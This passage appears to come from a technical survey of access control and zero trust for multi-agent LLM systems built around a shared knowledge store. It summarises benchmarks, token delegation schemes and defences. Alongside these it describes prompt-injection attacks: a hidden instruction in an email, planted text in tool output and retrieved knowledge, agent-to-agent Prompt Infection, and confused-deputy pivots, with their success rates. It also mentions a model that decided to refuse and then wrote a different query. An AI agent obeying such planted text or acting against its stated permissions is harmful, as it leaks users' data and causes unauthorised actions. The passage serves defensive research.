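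Thornton outlines a finer rule that labels each name with the set of tenants whose documents mention it. The walk could pass through any name that the user's tenant mentions, and the system would check the passages at the end of the walk. Nobody has tested this version, and the links would need care because the software describes each name to the model by its type and three of its relationships. If one of those relationships came from tenant 2's report, such as "R7 failed at cell 2", the proposal agent would learn it without seeing the report. Thornton's measure would not record that as a leak, because it does not count names without a tenant.

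The check relies on accurate labels. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Thornton flipped up to 5% of the secrecy labels at random and found no leaks, and attributes this to the tenant test, which those errors do not affect. That explanation covers only leaks between tenants. A restricted document in the user's own tenant that was mislabelled as public would pass both tests. In another trial, the attacker forged tenant labels on planted documents, at rates up to 10%. Again nothing leaked, because the forgeries changed only the labels on the attacker's own documents.

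Neither trial covers the most worrying error, a wrong tenant label on a genuine document. A rough calculation suggests it would matter. Suppose the walk reaches 16 items from other tenants, all at a level the user may read, and 1% of all documents carry a random wrong tenant label. With four tenants, a third of those errors would name the user's own tenant. The chance that at least one of the 16 gets through is then 1 − (1 − 0.01/3)^16, or about 5% per query. The ingestion software, not the uploader, should therefore assign the labels, as Thornton recommends. Documents planted by an attacker can do other damage even when their labels are correct.

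### Models that check their own SQL

Generated SQL is easier to control than a similarity search because the database can check the finished query and reject it if it uses a forbidden column. But a rejection leaves the user without an answer, even though the model might have found a permitted way to answer the question. Several research groups have therefore tested whether the model can apply the permissions while writing the query.

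*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) builds on Spider and BIRD, two standard collections of questions with reference SQL. The researchers gave each of 233 databases four roles, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables. The model received the question, the database's structure and the role's permissions, and had to write the SQL or refuse. The researchers compared using a single prompt, adding a second model call to check the SQL against the permissions, and training the model further (fine-tuning) on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

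Their score combines precision P, the share of refusals that were right, with recall R, the share of forbidden requests that the model refused:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Design | F1 on Spider | F1 on BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, single prompt | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a second call as checker | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

The second call, the checker, helped every model in the study but didn't make any of them safe. With it, GPT-4o-mini's recall on Spider was 0.862, so about 14% of forbidden requests still got through. On BIRD only about 5% did, but more than a fifth of the refusals were mistaken. Fine-tuning gave the best score on the databases the model was trained for, but a poor score on others. The design with a checker also did worse with long permission lists, scoring 0.69 on BIRD compared with 0.90 for short ones.

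*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 53 databases and 21,502 question-role pairs. A language model proposed a set of roles for each database, and the set was kept only if at least three of four human experts approved it. The permissions cover individual columns and operations, so a role may be able to read a column but not change it. A violation occurs when the tested model answers a request it should have refused, or answers a permitted request with SQL that breaks the policy. LiveSQLBench, the hardest of the three collections, also includes requests to change data.

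| Model | Violations on Spider | Violations on BIRD | Violations on LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| Snowflake-R1-7B, a specialist in SQL | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

These percentages are shares of all requests, including permitted ones. About 47% of the pairs from Spider and 65% of those from BIRD should be refused, so the specialist model almost never refused. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

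This benchmark counts some queries as violations even though they would leak nothing. On BIRD, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations in 1,534 questions. In roughly 126 of them, the SQL used only permitted columns, so it would have disclosed nothing forbidden, but it usually answered the question wrongly. Similarly, an agent that asked for cell 2's throughput and received cell 1's would have a wrong answer but no forbidden data. In about 69 cases, or 4.5% of all questions, the model tried to read a real forbidden column. A check in the database would stop those 69 queries and let the other 126 run.

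A model can still gain access to forbidden columns when their names are left out of its prompt. Hiding the names lowered the violation rate of four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) by 4 to 13 percentage points, but raised GPT-5-mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%. Without the full list of columns, GPT-5-mini more often answered a different question from the one it had received. It also guessed the names of real forbidden columns in 144 cases, up from 69.

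On Spider, fine-tuning cut the violations of another SQL specialist, Llama-3-SQLCoder-8B, from about 50% to 5.6%. But wrongful refusals of permitted requests rose from zero to 20.4% of all cases, and the share of permitted requests that the model answered correctly and within the policy fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. Fei and colleagues see a model's judgement as useful for refusing early or finding a permitted query, but not as a replacement for the database's own check, and they keep deterministic enforcement outside the model.

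### Blocking forbidden columns as the model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software can rule out particular tokens at each step. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, used this to apply a policy that gives each column one of four settings, rather than just "may read" or "may not read".

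| Setting | May appear in the results | May join tables or select rows | May go into a count, total or average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition only | No | Yes | No |
| Aggregate only | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No |

If `salary` is set to aggregate only, the model can write `AVG(salary)` but cannot list individual salaries. Whenever the next token would begin a column name, the software works out from the SQL so far which use the column would have. It then computes

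Allowed = {c in scope : the policy for c permits this use}

and sets the score of every other column to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it. If no column is left, the software discards the unfinished query and returns a refusal.

The method produced no violations across three open-weight models and three benchmarks. The results below compare the four approaches using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder on a version of Spider with these settings.

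| Method | Output broke the policy | Output obeyed the policy and ran |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 30.7% | 50.1% |
| Up to three retries after a violation | 0.4% | 50.2% |
| Second call as checker | 13.0% | 28.1% |
| Blocked columns | 0% | 88.7% |

The results in the last column improve because the model can continue with another database column when one is blocked, whereas a checker can only reject the whole query. These results do not measure whether the answers were right. On the questions whose reference SQL obeyed the policy, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model returned the correct result 48.2% of the time with this method. The smaller models did somewhat worse with it than with ordinary prompting.

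The guarantee covers only basic SQL, one query at a time. The method also needs access to the model's token scores, so it can't be used with the commercial models in the study. It guarantees that the query obeys the policy, but the policy may still allow a query that reveals data it appears to protect. If `name` is public and `salary` is aggregate only, a query for the average salary of employees named May Ryan is allowed. In Kirrane and colleagues' sample data, that average is her own salary, 33,000. To prevent this, an operator would have to add a minimum group size, but combining several queries can get around that limit.

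An ordinary program reads the policy and removes the forbidden choices while the model generates the SQL, so the model makes no decision about permissions. The database should still check the finished SQL, because an attacker who controls the agent may find a way to send a statement that bypasses this program.

### Building permissions into the model

The case for teaching the model itself about permissions is stronger when there is no query to check. If a company trains one model on documents from every department, knowledge from the personnel files is spread through the model's parameters, and no database can check an employee's permissions before the model answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Chain-of-Authorization* that filters before and after the model are separate from its reasoning, and so work poorly when permissions are complex or change with the situation.

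Li and colleagues put permission labels for the user, the tools and the retrieved documents into the prompt. They fine-tune the model to write, before it answers, which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether to proceed. In tests with three models of up to 8 billion parameters, they report that unauthorised attempts almost never succeeded. For permitted work, accuracy on a test of tool calls stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, but on a test of general knowledge, Mistral-7B scored 57.0% instead of 67.3%.

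For documents and tools, ordinary code is a simpler solution than training. The model learns that the required labels must be a subset of the user's labels. If the system already knows both sets, a few lines of code can compare them without error and withhold the document before the model reads it. The training adds most where nobody has labelled the knowledge needed to answer a question. Even then, the model may not act on the decision it writes. Fei and colleagues describe a case in which the specialist Snowflake model reasoned that a request required changing the data, which its role did not permit, and then wrote a read-only query instead of refusing.

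Activation steering works on the model's internal state and needs no training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces measurably different activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, depending on the permissions stated with it. They average the activations for each permission to get a reference point, or anchor. When a new question arrives, the system measures how far its activations h are from the anchor for the user's permission, c_p. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the system refuses. In between, it shifts the activations towards the user's anchor and away from the anchors c_j of permissions the user lacks:

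h′ = h + α(c_p − h) − β Σ_j (c_j − h)

The constants α and β set the strength of the two effects.

The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions addressed to five company departments. The researchers measured violations by counting restricted terms in the answers, which can miss an answer that gives away the same information in other words. Steering cut violations by up to 86.5% compared with a prompt containing no permission rules. Compared with a prompt that stated the rules, the reduction was about 85% for Gemma-7B, 67% for Llama3-8B and 50% for Qwen3-8B.

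Attackers who pretended to have a different role still succeeded in 8% to 10% of attempts, down from about 28% to 31% with the rules in the prompt. But a compromised agent can try repeatedly. Even at 8.4% per attempt, the lowest rate in the study, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 58% of the time.

A remainder of this size is tolerable only if something else limits what the model can reveal. Retrieved data needs a deterministic check before it reaches the model, because no check is as reliable once a passage is in the model's context. For knowledge stored in the model's parameters, the only comparable measures are keeping restricted documents out of the training data or training separate models for groups with different permissions.

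## Identity, delegation and zero trust between agents

An access check compares a request with somebody's permissions. If a person asks one agent for help and that agent passes part of the work to another, the relevant permissions could be those of the person, of either agent, or of whoever will read the result. The knowledge base also needs evidence that the second agent is working for the person. Older networks often accepted any request from inside the network without resolving these questions.

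### The tenets of zero trust

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the usual reference for zero trust. It describes how networks checked users at the edge and then gave them broad access, so an attacker who got in could move around freely. It recommends designing every system as if an attacker were already inside. Its definition of a requester includes applications and other non-human entities, so it covers AI agents, although it was written before today's agents existed.

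Four of their seven tenets matter most here.

| Tenet | What it requires in the operator's system |
|---|---|
| Every data source and computing service is a resource | The store needs access rules, and so does any agent that other agents can call |
| Access lasts for one session and includes only what the task needs | Access for work on intent A does not carry over to intent B, and reading the store brings no power over the network |
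| A dynamic policy decides access | The decision can depend on the agent's task, its software version and whether its recent queries look unusual |
| Checks come before access and continue during use | A new request for `target` needs its own decision, even from an agent that is already reading `throughput` |

Authenticating once per session suits people better than agents, because an agent can send thousands of queries in one session and read hostile text halfway through. Rose and colleagues propose repeating the check after certain events, such as a request for a new resource or unusual activity. An operator could also repeat it when an agent reads text from outside, though reducing the agent's permissions at that point would help more than authenticating it again.

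Rose and colleagues also explain where the check should take place. They define an implicit trust zone as an area where everyone who has passed a checkpoint is trusted equally, such as an airport boarding area, and they want it to be as small as possible. If the only checkpoint is at the entrance to the store, the zone contains all ten triples. The Ericsson scheme shrinks the zone to one predicate, and a rule about subjects can shrink it to one triple.

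The tenets of zero trust are deliberately technology-neutral. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* adds voluntary example designs, developed with 24 collaborators, for giving staff and partners secure access from any device. An operator still has to decide whose permissions an agent should use and which credential should carry them.

### Whose permissions apply

Suppose tenant 1's account manager asks the proposal agent how cell 1 is performing and wants to forward the answer to a repair contractor. Let P, U and C be the sets of triples that the agent, the manager and the contractor may read.

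- P has five triples: both `throughput` facts, both `coversCell` facts and the one `target`.
- U has four: everything about cell 1 and intent A, including who owns the intent.
- C has four: both `throughput` facts and both `coversCell` facts.

| Permissions applied | Triples available | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own, P | 5 | The manager can learn tenant 2's throughput by asking the agent |
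| The user's own, U | 4 | A hijacked agent can read everything the manager can, including `ownedBy`, which the task does not need |
| Agent and user, P ∩ U | 3 | The agent cannot use data that the manager may not see, even to give a harmless answer |
| Agent, user and recipient, P ∩ U ∩ C | 2 | The answer cannot mention the target of 300 |

The first option makes the agent a confused deputy, but it is the only one available to the grounding agent, which measures the network around the clock and does not act for any user. The second option is more dangerous for more senior users.

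Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and the user hold is a sensible default, but it blocks some useful work. If the manager asks whether traffic could move to cell 2, the agent needs cell 2's throughput to answer, but the manager is not allowed to read that figure. A plain "no" would reveal only that cell 2 has little spare capacity. To allow that answer, the operator would need a separate rule that lets the agent use the figure without showing it to the manager.

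In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue for the last option. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message. Alice's assistant looks up a project's revenue, finds that it is $7 million, and drafts a reply proposing 7 May, which Alice sends without noticing anything odd. Her permissions cannot prevent this leak, because she is allowed to read the revenue figure. Bhatt and colleagues would let the assistant use a document only if Alice and every recipient are allowed to read it. Otherwise the assistant must get Alice's explicit consent or, if it sends replies automatically, leave the document out.

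The rule stops the leak without detecting the hidden instruction. But it is very restrictive when Bob works for another company and can read none of Alice's files, because the assistant then cannot use any of them without asking her. Consent is also a weak safeguard, as Yan's experiment showed. Bhatt and colleagues report a deployment in Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, but it covers only a corresponding rule for training, which lets people use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document in its training data.

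A shared store makes recipients harder to identify, because an agent that writes a fact cannot know who will read it later. No predicate in the example is readable by all five agents, so a note open to all of them could contain nothing from the store. Even a note with one reader can break the rule. The prediction agent calculates `predictedThroughput` from `throughput`, but the evaluation agent may read `predictedThroughput` and not `throughput`. Strictly applied, the rule would forbid the prediction of 340. The operator therefore has to authorise some releases explicitly, for instance by stating that a prediction may go to agents that cannot see the measurements behind it.

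### How a credential narrows at each hop

Delegation means that one principal passes some of its authority to another. If the proposal agent gave its access token to the prediction agent, the prediction agent could do everything the proposal agent can. Attenuation avoids this by narrowing what the credential allows when it is passed on.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are a well-known kind of attenuating token. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. The store has a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier and the code s₀. Any holder can add a condition c₁, then another condition c₂, by using the latest code as the next key:

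s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Let c₁ be "only `throughput`, `target` and `coversCell`" and c₂ be "only the throughput of cell 1". The proposal agent holds s₁, adds c₂ and passes s₂ to the prediction agent. The prediction agent cannot remove c₂, because it would need s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. The store recomputes the chain from K and checks both conditions.

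Every service that verifies a macaroon needs K, so any of them could also forge one. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can produce. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds a chain of signed blocks. With the operator's predicates as scopes, it would work like this:

1. The account manager's system signs the first block. It contains the manager's identity, the permitted scope (reading `throughput`, `target` and `coversCell`), a spending ceiling, the maximum number of delegations and an expiry time.
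2. The proposal agent adds a block that names the prediction agent, narrows the scope to `throughput` and gives a reason for the delegation. It signs this block with its own key.
3. The prediction agent sends the whole chain with its query. The store checks every signature and runs the query only if every block allows it.
4. When the work is finished, the prediction agent can add a block with the result and the cost. This is only its own report unless someone else verifies and countersigns it.

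Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token in Prakash's tests, and checking a chain of five took less than a millisecond. AIP also rejected all 600 attack attempts, but these were six simple violations, such as presenting an expired token, repeated 100 times each, so the result mainly shows that the software applies its own rules. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. The other two violated AIP's added limit on the number of delegations and its requirement to give a reason. Any text counts as a reason, so a hijacked agent could invent one.

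Attenuation is awkward when a specialist needs a permission that the agent above it lacks. The prediction agent has to write `predictedThroughput`, but the proposal agent doesn't have that permission and so cannot pass it on. The operator could give the first agent in each chain every permission that the later ones need, but that would make it the most valuable agent to attack. Alternatively, the prediction agent could write under its own profile and read under the delegated credential. It would then have authority from two sources, as Hardy's compiler did, and the store would have to determine which one applies to each operation.

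It can also be unclear whether one scope is narrower than another. Reading `throughput` is narrower than reading `throughput` and `target`, but reading the average of both cells is neither narrower nor wider than reading cell 1's figure. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes ways to restrict a delegation, including by time, by chain length and by requiring approval from several principals, but leaves the general meaning of "narrower" to each field of application.

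Narrow credentials can still allow too much in combination. Suppose the manager permits one network change tonight, and the first agent delegates the job to two others, each with permission for one change. Each agent can stay within its limit and the network will still change twice. AIP would not prevent this, because it applies spending ceilings to each token separately and leaves other software to track the total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) also distinguishes limiting a scope from sharing out something that only one agent can use. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves the change before making it. The system must check how many changes remain and reserve one in a single indivisible step, or two agents could both reserve the last one.

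### Limits on contact and on combinations

A system can also control which agents may contact each other. In SAGA, by Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), every agent belongs to a registered user, who writes a contact policy for it. A central service called the Provider stores the policies and a supply of one-time keys for each agent. When agent B tries to contact agent A, the Provider checks A's policy and, if it allows the contact, gives B one of A's keys. B presents the key to A, the two agents derive a shared secret from it, and A issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. B attaches the token to each request and must return to the Provider once the token expires or reaches its request limit.

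These limits multiply, so if the policy allows B 15 keys and each token covers 10 requests, B can send 150 requests before A's owner has to renew anything. If each token covers more requests, agents contact the Provider less often, but a compromised agent has more time. With 10 requests per token and the machines on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each of three test tasks, less than 0.6% of the total time.

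SAGA blocked seven of the eight attacks that Syros and colleagues tried. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token ran out. The token doesn't list permitted operations, so the agent receiving a request still has to decide what to do with it. The design also depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) explains that the Provider is both the registry and the access control engine, so anyone who took it over would control both.

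Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines attenuation with a memory of what the agents have already done. A scope has four parts: resources R, types of action A, classes of data D, and forbidden pairs of actions X. At each delegation, the software combines the parent's scope with the limits of the new agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

As a task is delegated, the permitted sets can only shrink and the list of forbidden pairs of actions can only grow. If "read confidential data" and "send outside the company" form a forbidden pair, a gateway outside the model refuses the second action once any agent in the session has performed the first, even though each action would pass a check on its own. Any budget the parent has already used also counts against agents further down the chain, so delegating a task does not reset its limits.

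Muruaga tested the system on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, and assumed that the model always obeys the attacker. Every attack therefore succeeded without the defence.

| Forbidden pairs | Data theft that succeeded (544 cases) | Direct harm that succeeded (510 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% |

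The attacks that still caused direct harm needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. The results also depend on correct labels. In another benchmark, the labelling software classified DataExfiltrationTool as an ordinary "write" tool, so the rule against reading data and then sending it did not apply.

In live tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when approval was simulated. The memory also covers only one session, so an agent that reads data in one session and sends it in another passes the check. Agents that share a store often work in separate sessions, so the store would need to keep its own record of where sensitive facts came from.

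### How a correct policy loses its limits

Restrictions can be lost when software turns a policy into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy correctly records both the content and the recipient. But the mail service supports only a general permission to send mail, so the system issues a credential that lets the agent send anything to anyone. The mail service checks this credential correctly each time, but it can't enforce the original limits because the credential doesn't include them.

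Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as an inclusion:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow in practice. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The condition fails in the mail example because the left side includes a message to Bob and the right side does not.

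The operator could make the same mistake with a database account. If its policy lets the proposal agent read the throughput of cells under intent A, ⟦P⟧ contains one fact, `cell1 throughput 310`. An account with permission to read `throughput` would let the agent read two facts, including one that belongs to tenant 2.

An implementation that allows less than the policy still meets the condition, but some legitimate work will fail. Software can check the inclusion automatically if the policy and the effects are written in a simple enough formal language, the translation α misses no possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The second requirement is hard to meet because tools change. For example, if a forecasting service starts sending its inputs to another company, the effects of a call become wider even though the call and the credential look the same.

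One remedy is to put the missing limits back into the credential. Muruaga's approval tokens contain a hash, a short fingerprint, of the exact action, target and parameters, and each works only once. A token for sending the summary to Alice would not match a message to Bob or an altered summary. Even correcting a spelling mistake would require a new token, so this method suits rare and important actions. For routine ones, a gateway in front of the mail service could check the recipient and content against the policy, if the agent cannot reach the mail service directly.

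### A test with a fully hijacked agent

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) proposes a standard for all such systems that does not rely on the model behaving well. Even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it, its credential must not work from another machine, and its actions must leave a record that identifies who delegated them.

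They considered four threats and built a broker to stop them. The broker is a program between the agents and their tools. The table gives examples of these threats in the operator's system.

| Threat | Example | The broker's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Injected text makes an agent working on cell 1 change cell 2 | The token covers only cell 1 |
| Token theft | An attacker copies the prediction agent's token to another machine | The token works only with that agent's own identity |
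| Privilege escalation | The proposal agent requests permission to write `status` | A new token can only be narrower than the old one |
| Compromised sub-agent | An agent with one forecast to make downloads the whole store | Each delegation covers only the subtask |

Dantuluri and Sundi then examined four widely used frameworks. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and the agent's calls outside its task went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three prevents any of the four threats. None is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add authorization themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph by a different method.

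The fourth was the Model Context Protocol, which Dantuluri and Sundi judged from the July 2026 revision of its authorization specification. The specification is based on OAuth 2.1 and ties each token to one server, so a token stolen from one server does not work on another. They count this as partial protection against theft and find no protection against the other three threats. The specification provides short-lived tokens, which servers check outside the model, but it has no way to narrow authority at each hop between agents or to trace it back along the chain. Their tables are inconsistent. In one, the protocol gets partial credit for rotating keys and revoking access but none for auditing, while in another it gets partial credit for auditing but none for the other two.

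MCP servers often don't meet the specification. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers it tested had at least one flaw.

Other standards supply some of the missing parts. Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, standardises how they authenticate, but its scopes are broad. OAuth Token Exchange lets a service swap one token for another that records who is acting for whom. Prakash writes that the new token keeps no record of the original chain, but Muruaga and Dantuluri and Sundi both point out that the standard has fields for it. However, recording the chain does not reduce the permissions passed along it, and the standard does not require each new token to allow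 less than the last.

The broker stopped all four threats and 11 further attacks on its design, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of them, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on an unrestricted token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

These results are less impressive than they sound. Random forgeries almost never succeed against a properly signed token, and the figures of 1.5 and 8,100 follow directly from the scopes that Dantuluri and Sundi assigned. The broker blocks a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside what the token permits. If the task includes changing cell 1, injected text can still cause a harmful change there. The tests involved no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to any of the frameworks. Their company,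 VotalAI, sells a related product, and they have not released the broker's code. The standard is sound and does not depend on their product, since any operator can ask what each agent's credentials would allow if an attacker chose every call.

### When the sender is genuine and the content is false

One objection to zero trust is that it checks who sent a message but not whether the message is true. If a compromised grounding agent writes a false figure, such as `cell1 throughput 90`, the message passes every check and the proposal agent reads it as coming from a legitimate source. Prakash explicitly states that AIP does not protect against misuse within the granted scope, and the single-action attacks that got past Muruaga's system show how much harm such misuse can do.

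Zero trust partly addresses this problem. Rose and colleagues allow access policies to take account of unusual behaviour, so a sudden fall in throughput from 310 to 90 could trigger a review. But real cells do sometimes fail, and an attacker could lower the figure gradually. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* and want formal verification of every model output. Verification could establish that a throughput value is a number within the permitted range, but not that the cell really delivers 90.

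Identity still helps in judging content because it shows where a fact came from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a source that supplies evidence for a decision from one with the authority to make it. A company directory can show which address belongs to Alice, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob cannot add him to the permitted recipients. Even a source limited to answering "yes" or "no" needs authority if its answer releases confidential data.

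The operator could apply this by recording who wrote each triple. The grounding agent's figures would count as evidence about the network, and the actuation agent would carry out a major change only if a human reviewer had written the approval. A false measurement could still mislead the reviewer. To catch it, the operator needs a second measurement that the grounding agent can't write or change, such as one from customers' devices.

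## How a compromised agent reaches other agents and data

Lateral movement means using control of one component to gain access to, or influence over, others. It often accompanies privilege escalation and data theft, but each can happen without the others. Suppose an attacker uses injected text to take control of the grounding agent, which may read `coversCell` and write `throughput`. If the agent also finds a way to write `status`, that is privilege escalation. If it sends the list of covered cells to an outsider, that is data theft, even though it had permission to read the list. If it writes a false throughput figure and the proposal agent acts on it, the attacker has moved laterally, using only a permission the operator meant the agent to have.

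Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation more broadly, as any action outside the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request. All three examples would qualify. The definition is useful for judging an incident afterwards, but an access check cannot apply it directly because, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, that smallest set is often unknown in advance.

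### Four routes out of one agent

A compromised agent can most easily reach other agents and data through a permission its job never required. With open access to the store, a compromised grounding agent can write an approval itself without having to deceive anyone. A broad role with inherited permissions creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

A compromised agent can also gain access with someone else's credentials if it finds them in a file, a log or a message. If the proposal agent's token appeared in a fault report, the grounding agent could present it and read `target`. The store would apply the proposal agent's profile, so every check would pass. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker prevents this by tying each token to its holder's identity, but a credential that many agents share has no single holder to tie it to.

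An agent can also ask a more privileged agent to act for it, which makes the second agent a confused deputy. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with a search agent that a user had installed from an outside source. The search agent had no access to the front door lock, but it sent a message to the other agents on the system, and the agent that controlled the lock opened the door. A benign search agent could cause the same result after reading a web page with planted text. The researchers reproduced the attack on other multi-agent frameworks but did not measure how often it succeeds.

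The last route is through shared data, where one agent writes a false fact or an instruction and others read it later. Ji and colleagues tested planted instructions on an unprotected agent, first in a tool's output and then in material retrieved from a knowledge store.

| Intended harm | Success when planted in a tool's output | Success when planted in retrieved knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 7.2% | 49.7% |
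| Physical | 21.8% | 80.0% |
| To data security | 18.7% | 58.3% |

The agent followed the planted text far more often when it came from the knowledge store, perhaps because it treats retrieved knowledge as background for its own task. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that puts each tool in its own compartment under a central planner, blocked every attack in the middle column, but between 43% and 55% of attacks still succeeded when the poisoned knowledge reached the planner.

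### Calculating the reach of each agent

A compromised agent's direct reach is the data it can read or write with its own permissions. The operator's store has seven predicates, each with separate read and write rights, so an agent with open access holds 14 rights. Under the profiles in the worked example, the grounding agent keeps two.

Influence needs a different calculation. Let W(A) be the predicates that agent A may write and R(B) the predicates that agent B may read. Draw an arrow from A to B if

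W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅,

which means that A can write at least one predicate that B reads. This is Parisel's arrow without the distance score. An influence path is a chain of such arrows. The profiles produce seven:

- `throughput` links grounding to proposal and to prediction.
- `proposedFor` links proposal to prediction, to evaluation and to actuation.
- `predictedThroughput` links prediction to evaluation.
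- `status` links evaluation to actuation.

| Compromised agent | Rights with open access | Rights under its profile | Agents it can influence through the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 14 | 2 | Proposal, prediction, evaluation, actuation |
| Proposal | 14 | 4 | Prediction, evaluation, actuation |
| Prediction | 14 | 3 | Evaluation, actuation |
| Evaluation | 14 | 4 | Actuation |
| Actuation | 14 | 2 | None |

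With open access, every agent can influence every other, which makes 20 ordered pairs. The profiles cut the total number of rights by 79%, from 70 to 15, but the number of pairs only by half, to 10. The grounding agent has the widest influence but one of the two smallest sets of rights, so an operator that ranked its agents by permissions alone would give it low priority for protection.

Suppose the compromised grounding agent reports that cell 1 delivers 290 megabits per second, when the true figure is 310 and the target is 300. The proposal agent finds a shortfall and suggests a remedy. The prediction agent uses the false figure to estimate the remedy's effect. The evaluation agent compares the estimate with the target and approves the remedy, and the actuation agent then alters a cell that was working properly. All five agents stay within their profiles, and the four uncompromised ones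 do their jobs correctly. A false report of 310 for cell 2 would instead hide a real fault.

An arrow shows only that influence is possible. How much control the attacker gains depends on what the written value can contain. If the value must be a number, the attacker can trigger or prevent a remedy but cannot dictate which one the proposal agent chooses. If the store accepted free text as a throughput value, the attacker could plant an instruction there. If the proposal agent obeyed it, the attacker would also gain that agent's four rights and could try the same thing on the next agent. The store should therefore reject any throughput value that is not a number.

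A compromised proposal agent could also misdirect the actuation agent, because the approval in the store names action 9 but not the intent it was for. The proposal agent could wait until action 9 is approved for intent B, then record it as a remedy for intent A. The actuation agent would find an approved action and apply it in the wrong place. Muruaga's approval tokens would prevent this because each covers one exact action and target.

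Data travels in the same direction as influence. The grounding agent reads only `coversCell`, which no agent writes, so the other agents cannot leak anything to it through the store. Agents further along the chain receive facts that depend on all the other agents' work. A compromise at the start of the chain mainly threatens the data's accuracy, while one further along threatens its secrecy more.

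The network itself also links the agents, though the table doesn't show this. The actuation agent changes the network and the grounding agent measures it, so a compromised actuation agent can influence all the others by changing what the grounding agent measures. The grounding agent could also learn roughly where the hidden target lies by noticing which of its reports lead to a change.

### What "cannot pivot" means

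Abdelrazek and colleagues argue that their scheme limits lateral movement. An attacker who takes over a monitoring agent, they write, cannot reach actuation or grounding triples, because the agent's profile does not include those predicates.

The claim about direct reach is sound if the reasoner finds every predicate in a query and also checks writes. The reduction from 14 rights to two is a real gain. But the argument rests on the authorization rule, and Abdelrazek and colleagues did not test it against an attacker. The argument also assumes that the attacker has only the monitoring agent's credentials. An attacker who found another agent's token would also gain that agent's profile.

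The claim does not rule out that the attacker can affect what the actuation agent does. Abdelrazek and colleagues treat every predicate as a separate trust boundary, but the agents exist to pass facts across them. Any access rule that removed the path from `throughput` to actuation would also prevent the operator's agents from repairing slow cells.

### From Prompt Infection to a real incident

In 2024, Lee and Tiwari showed that an attack could spread from one agent to another like a computer virus. In their attack, called Prompt Infection, planted text makes an agent pass the same text on to other agents. The front-door demonstration by Ji and colleagues, published in January 2026, required only a single message to the right agent, with no copying.

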